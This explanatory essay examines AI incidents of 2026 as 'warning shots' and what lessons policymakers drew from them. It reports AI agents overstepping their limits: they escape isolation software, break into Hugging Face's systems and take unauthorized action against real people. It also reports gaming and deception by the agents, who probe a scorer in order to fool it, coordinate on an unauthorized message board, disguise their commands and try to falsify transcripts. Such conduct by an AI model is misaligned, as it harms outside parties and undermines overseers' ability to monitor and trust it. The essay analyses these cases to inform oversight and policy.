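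The researchers consider a warning shot successful only if it restrains AI development, but others would measure success differently. One of Elmore's readers put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in 10 million and expected people to overreact to AI. Another compared AI to aviation and thought accidents were useful mainly because engineers can study them in detail. A grid operator might think a country had learned the right lesson from a cyberattack if it repaired its power grid but did not slow AI.

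### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how an autonomous system of AI agents broke into the company's internal systems. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it, and it reported the breach to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but safety filters that could not distinguish investigators from attackers blocked their requests. The staff then switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers.

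Hugging Face wrote that this was not an argument against safety measures. But David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, used it to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handled without trouble, according to The Indian Express.

Five days after the first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the breach. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they had exploited previously unknown flaws in the software meant to isolate them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

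The announcement weakened Sacks's argument because the attack had come from American models with fewer restrictions than usual. The filters did hinder the defenders, and OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models. But OpenAI also later found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the same test.

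People with very different aims then used the breach to argue for what they already wanted. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the bill that would let the government shut down dangerous models. Mint reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the announcement "top notch propaganda" and the investor Bill Gurley asked for a criminal investigation. Sacks praised the president's light regulation. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure from within the industry for a fuller explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date at first.

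#### What the investigators found

The fuller explanation came on August 26 from two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who had investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the unauthorized message board had taken part in the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Until then, people had believed only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

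In July OpenAI had described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran.

These two accounts suggest different remedies. If the agents had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have hidden the answers better. Agents that falsify records undermine the evidence human supervisors rely on, which is a much more general problem.

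OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, called the breach a "warning shot". It traced part of the problem to training that had rewarded some kinds of cheating. It found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI therefore began training its models to stop safely when a task seems impossible.

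The company had earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages in May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. As with the foam that broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank, people saw the problem before it did serious damage but did not treat it as urgent.

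OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring. After the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also delayed its next model, Astra, though by November it had introduced an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said it was tightening safeguards partly because of Astra's capabilities, so the breach was not the only reason for the changes.

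Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says the incident was far more severe than she had expected. She thinks it may be the last clear warning, because later agents could hide their activity better. Similar incidents made the breach seem less exceptional. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found on July 28 that agents in 10 of its 122 runs of a security test had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Repeated incidents are better evidence of a general problem than a single one, but each new one surprises people less.

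#### The reaction in Washington

In September, over 1,300 computer scientists urged AI companies to slow their work and asked the government to intervene. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the pace of development. Sanger and Volz nevertheless found almost no substantive response in Washington. They contrasted this with the "1 percent doctrine" after the September 11 attacks, under which Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to act even on remote threats if the consequences would be terrible enough. A former cybersecurity official told them that technology executives sometimes called the president to object to a new policy, and he then changed or dropped it. Politicians also cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

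On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could help, since OpenAI's own staff had missed the importance of what they saw. But voluntary commitments do little to restrain a company that changes its mind.

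At a Senate hearing the next day, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said, "These are our warning shots." Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu reports that the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Sam Altman of OpenAI declined to appear.

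#### Which view fits best

How successful the warning was depends on the measure.

| Measure of success | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restraint on AI development | A temporary slowdown at OpenAI and voluntary federal commitments |
| Better defenses | Repaired flaws, more monitoring and wider access for defenders |
| Better understanding | A detailed independent report within six weeks |
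| No harmful overreaction | A mild federal response, so little overreaction |

The breach is evidence against the strongest form of the Lemoine effect, since people did not simply dismiss it. The heads of the leading laboratories backed a slowdown even though nobody died, which gives some support to the view that people can be persuaded without a disaster. The breach also supported Elmore's view, because prior beliefs strongly affected how people interpreted it. *Risk Awareness Moments* helps explain the mixed result by pointing out that an agreement between laboratories may require convincing only their leaders, whereas regulation requires convincing people in government. The breach seems to have persuaded more of the laboratory leaders than of the people in government.

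### The attack on Britain's welfare ministry

On November 26, 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected a cyberattack and took its online services down as a precaution. Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. His office said only, on the same day, that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says the government's assessment was not a completed forensic finding.

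Burnham used the DWP attack to argue that humans must always keep control of AI. That may be good policy, but the attack is weak evidence for it. No public evidence shows that humans lost control of the AI, and criminals may simply have misused an AI tool.

Better evidence supports a less dramatic lesson, that organizations need to get basic security right. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave this advice and said that the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks had exploited known weaknesses. In a case described at the Senate hearing, an AI system guided an attacker toward the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

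Burnham ordered a review of cyber defenses in every department, which fits this lesson. He also promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that was already before parliament when the attack happened.

The harm was limited. DWP reported on December 2 that regular payments had continued and that it had no evidence of lost customer data. The ministry had rehearsed its plan for taking services offline, and it assigned 600 extra staff to its telephone lines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that the main services returned within about a week. Much of the disruption was response damage, since the ministry had shut the services down itself.

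### From a breach to a mass-casualty disaster

Neither attack is known to have killed anyone, so they are a poor guide to how strongly a country would react to 40,000 deaths. Washington responded mildly to the Hugging Face breach, but it might not respond mildly to three weeks without electricity. Grief and fear would be much greater, and the attackers would be people the public could hate.

The two cases are better evidence about how people interpret an AI incident. Politicians and commentators drew lessons before investigators had established the facts, and one company held most of the evidence. These problems would probably be worse after a deadly attack. The independent findings on the Hugging Face breach came 41 days after the first disclosure. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about as quickly after September 11. A government could therefore pass a major surveillance law before it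 knew what the AI system had done.

The eight criteria give different results for the breach and the grid disaster.

| Criterion | Hugging Face breach | Grid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | It happened | Unknown for an attack this deadly |
| Timely | Probably | Only if governments can still restrain AI |
| Visceral | Weakly | Very strongly |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes, until similar cases followed | Yes in scale, less so in kind |
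| Attributed to AI | Yes | Uncertain at first |
| Backlash | Some | Mainly against the attackers or a suspected rival |
| Response available | Several bills and proposals | Many, including surveillance and emergency laws |

The grid disaster would get far more attention than the OpenAI incident, but it might do less to restrain AI. OpenAI admitted that its models had acted without orders, so people could blame the technology and the company. After the grid disaster, they could blame the five human attackers instead. The AI industry could then argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that the country needed better AI to defend itself. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts the same argument in the case of a bioweapon.

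A more accurate lesson would be about models that anyone can download, since the attackers used one. Governments could require tests before a company releases such a model, and engineers could make the grid harder to attack.

The criteria also leave out whether the response does more good than harm, which is one of the three tests of a lesson from past disasters. A country could meet all eight criteria by banning large training runs and giving the police permanent access to every home computer. The researchers would count the ban as a success, but the police powers could do lasting harm.

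### Preparing to learn the right lesson

Investigators can do better work if governments settle the investigators' powers before a disaster. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they noted. They also did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to fix the problem. Cotra writes that on their second-to-last day they discovered that the agents had tried to falsify transcripts. A slightly shorter visit might have missed one of the most worrying findings.

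All this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A company facing lawsuits over 40,000 deaths might not cooperate. A public body like the one that investigates American air crashes could demand the records and publish what it found. It could also address Senator Andy Kim's concern, raised at the hearing, that companies may never report many of their incidents.

Access alone may not be enough. If Anyone Builds It points out that NASA's engineers could trace the fatal Apollo 1 fire to probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft, whereas nobody understands AI models that well. The August findings partly answer this concern, because OpenAI found specific faults it could correct in its models' training and supervision, even though it could not fully explain their behavior.

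It is hard to plan for a crisis when officials may not know for days whether it is an accident, a crime or an act of war. In capability-based planning, military planners prepare abilities that would help in many situations instead of writing a separate plan for each. The "no-regret" measures in RAND's exercises follow the same idea. The incidents of 2026 suggest several useful abilities.

| Ability | Experience in 2026 |
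|---|---|
| Keep essential services going without the affected systems | DWP continued to pay pensions and benefits |
| Stop suspicious AI activity quickly | AISI contained its incident about an hour after discovering it, while OpenAI's agents operated for days |
| Keep detailed records | Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events |
| Analyze an attack independently | Hugging Face needed a model that it could run itself |

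In the grid disaster, fuel for hospital generators and manual controls at power stations would save lives no matter who the attackers were. They would also help prevent damage from the response, because a government that can restore some electricity within days has less reason to seek sweeping powers and more time to find out who was responsible.

Advocates can also draft responses in advance. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that people agree beforehand which events should count as a reason to act. Such an agreement would make it harder for skeptics to say after each incident that only a worse one would convince them. In terms of the Lemoine effect, it would set the threshold before companies and governments got used to crossing it.

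But ready-made plans also help opportunists. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and used the September 11 attacks as an excuse, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. The essay suggests that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in a similar way to ban superintelligence. A security agency could just as easily use the disaster to push a surveillance law it had ready, and a company could use it to ask for less regulation.

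One safeguard is to publish the draft early, together with the finding that would justify it. The shutdown bill that followed the Hugging Face breach shows the need for this, because its sponsors introduced it 34 days before the investigators reported. A shutdown order would probably have come too late to prevent the breach, because OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until July 20, after Hugging Face had contained it. The power to order a shutdown might still be useful in other cases, but the August findings more strongly supported better monitoring.

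A prepared law could also expire unless the investigation supported it. After the grid attack, for example, parliament could restrict the release of powerful downloadable models for 90 days and extend the restriction only if investigators confirmed that such a model had made the attack possible. If they found that the attack had depended mainly on an engineer's stolen password, the restriction would end and the money could go to securing the grid.
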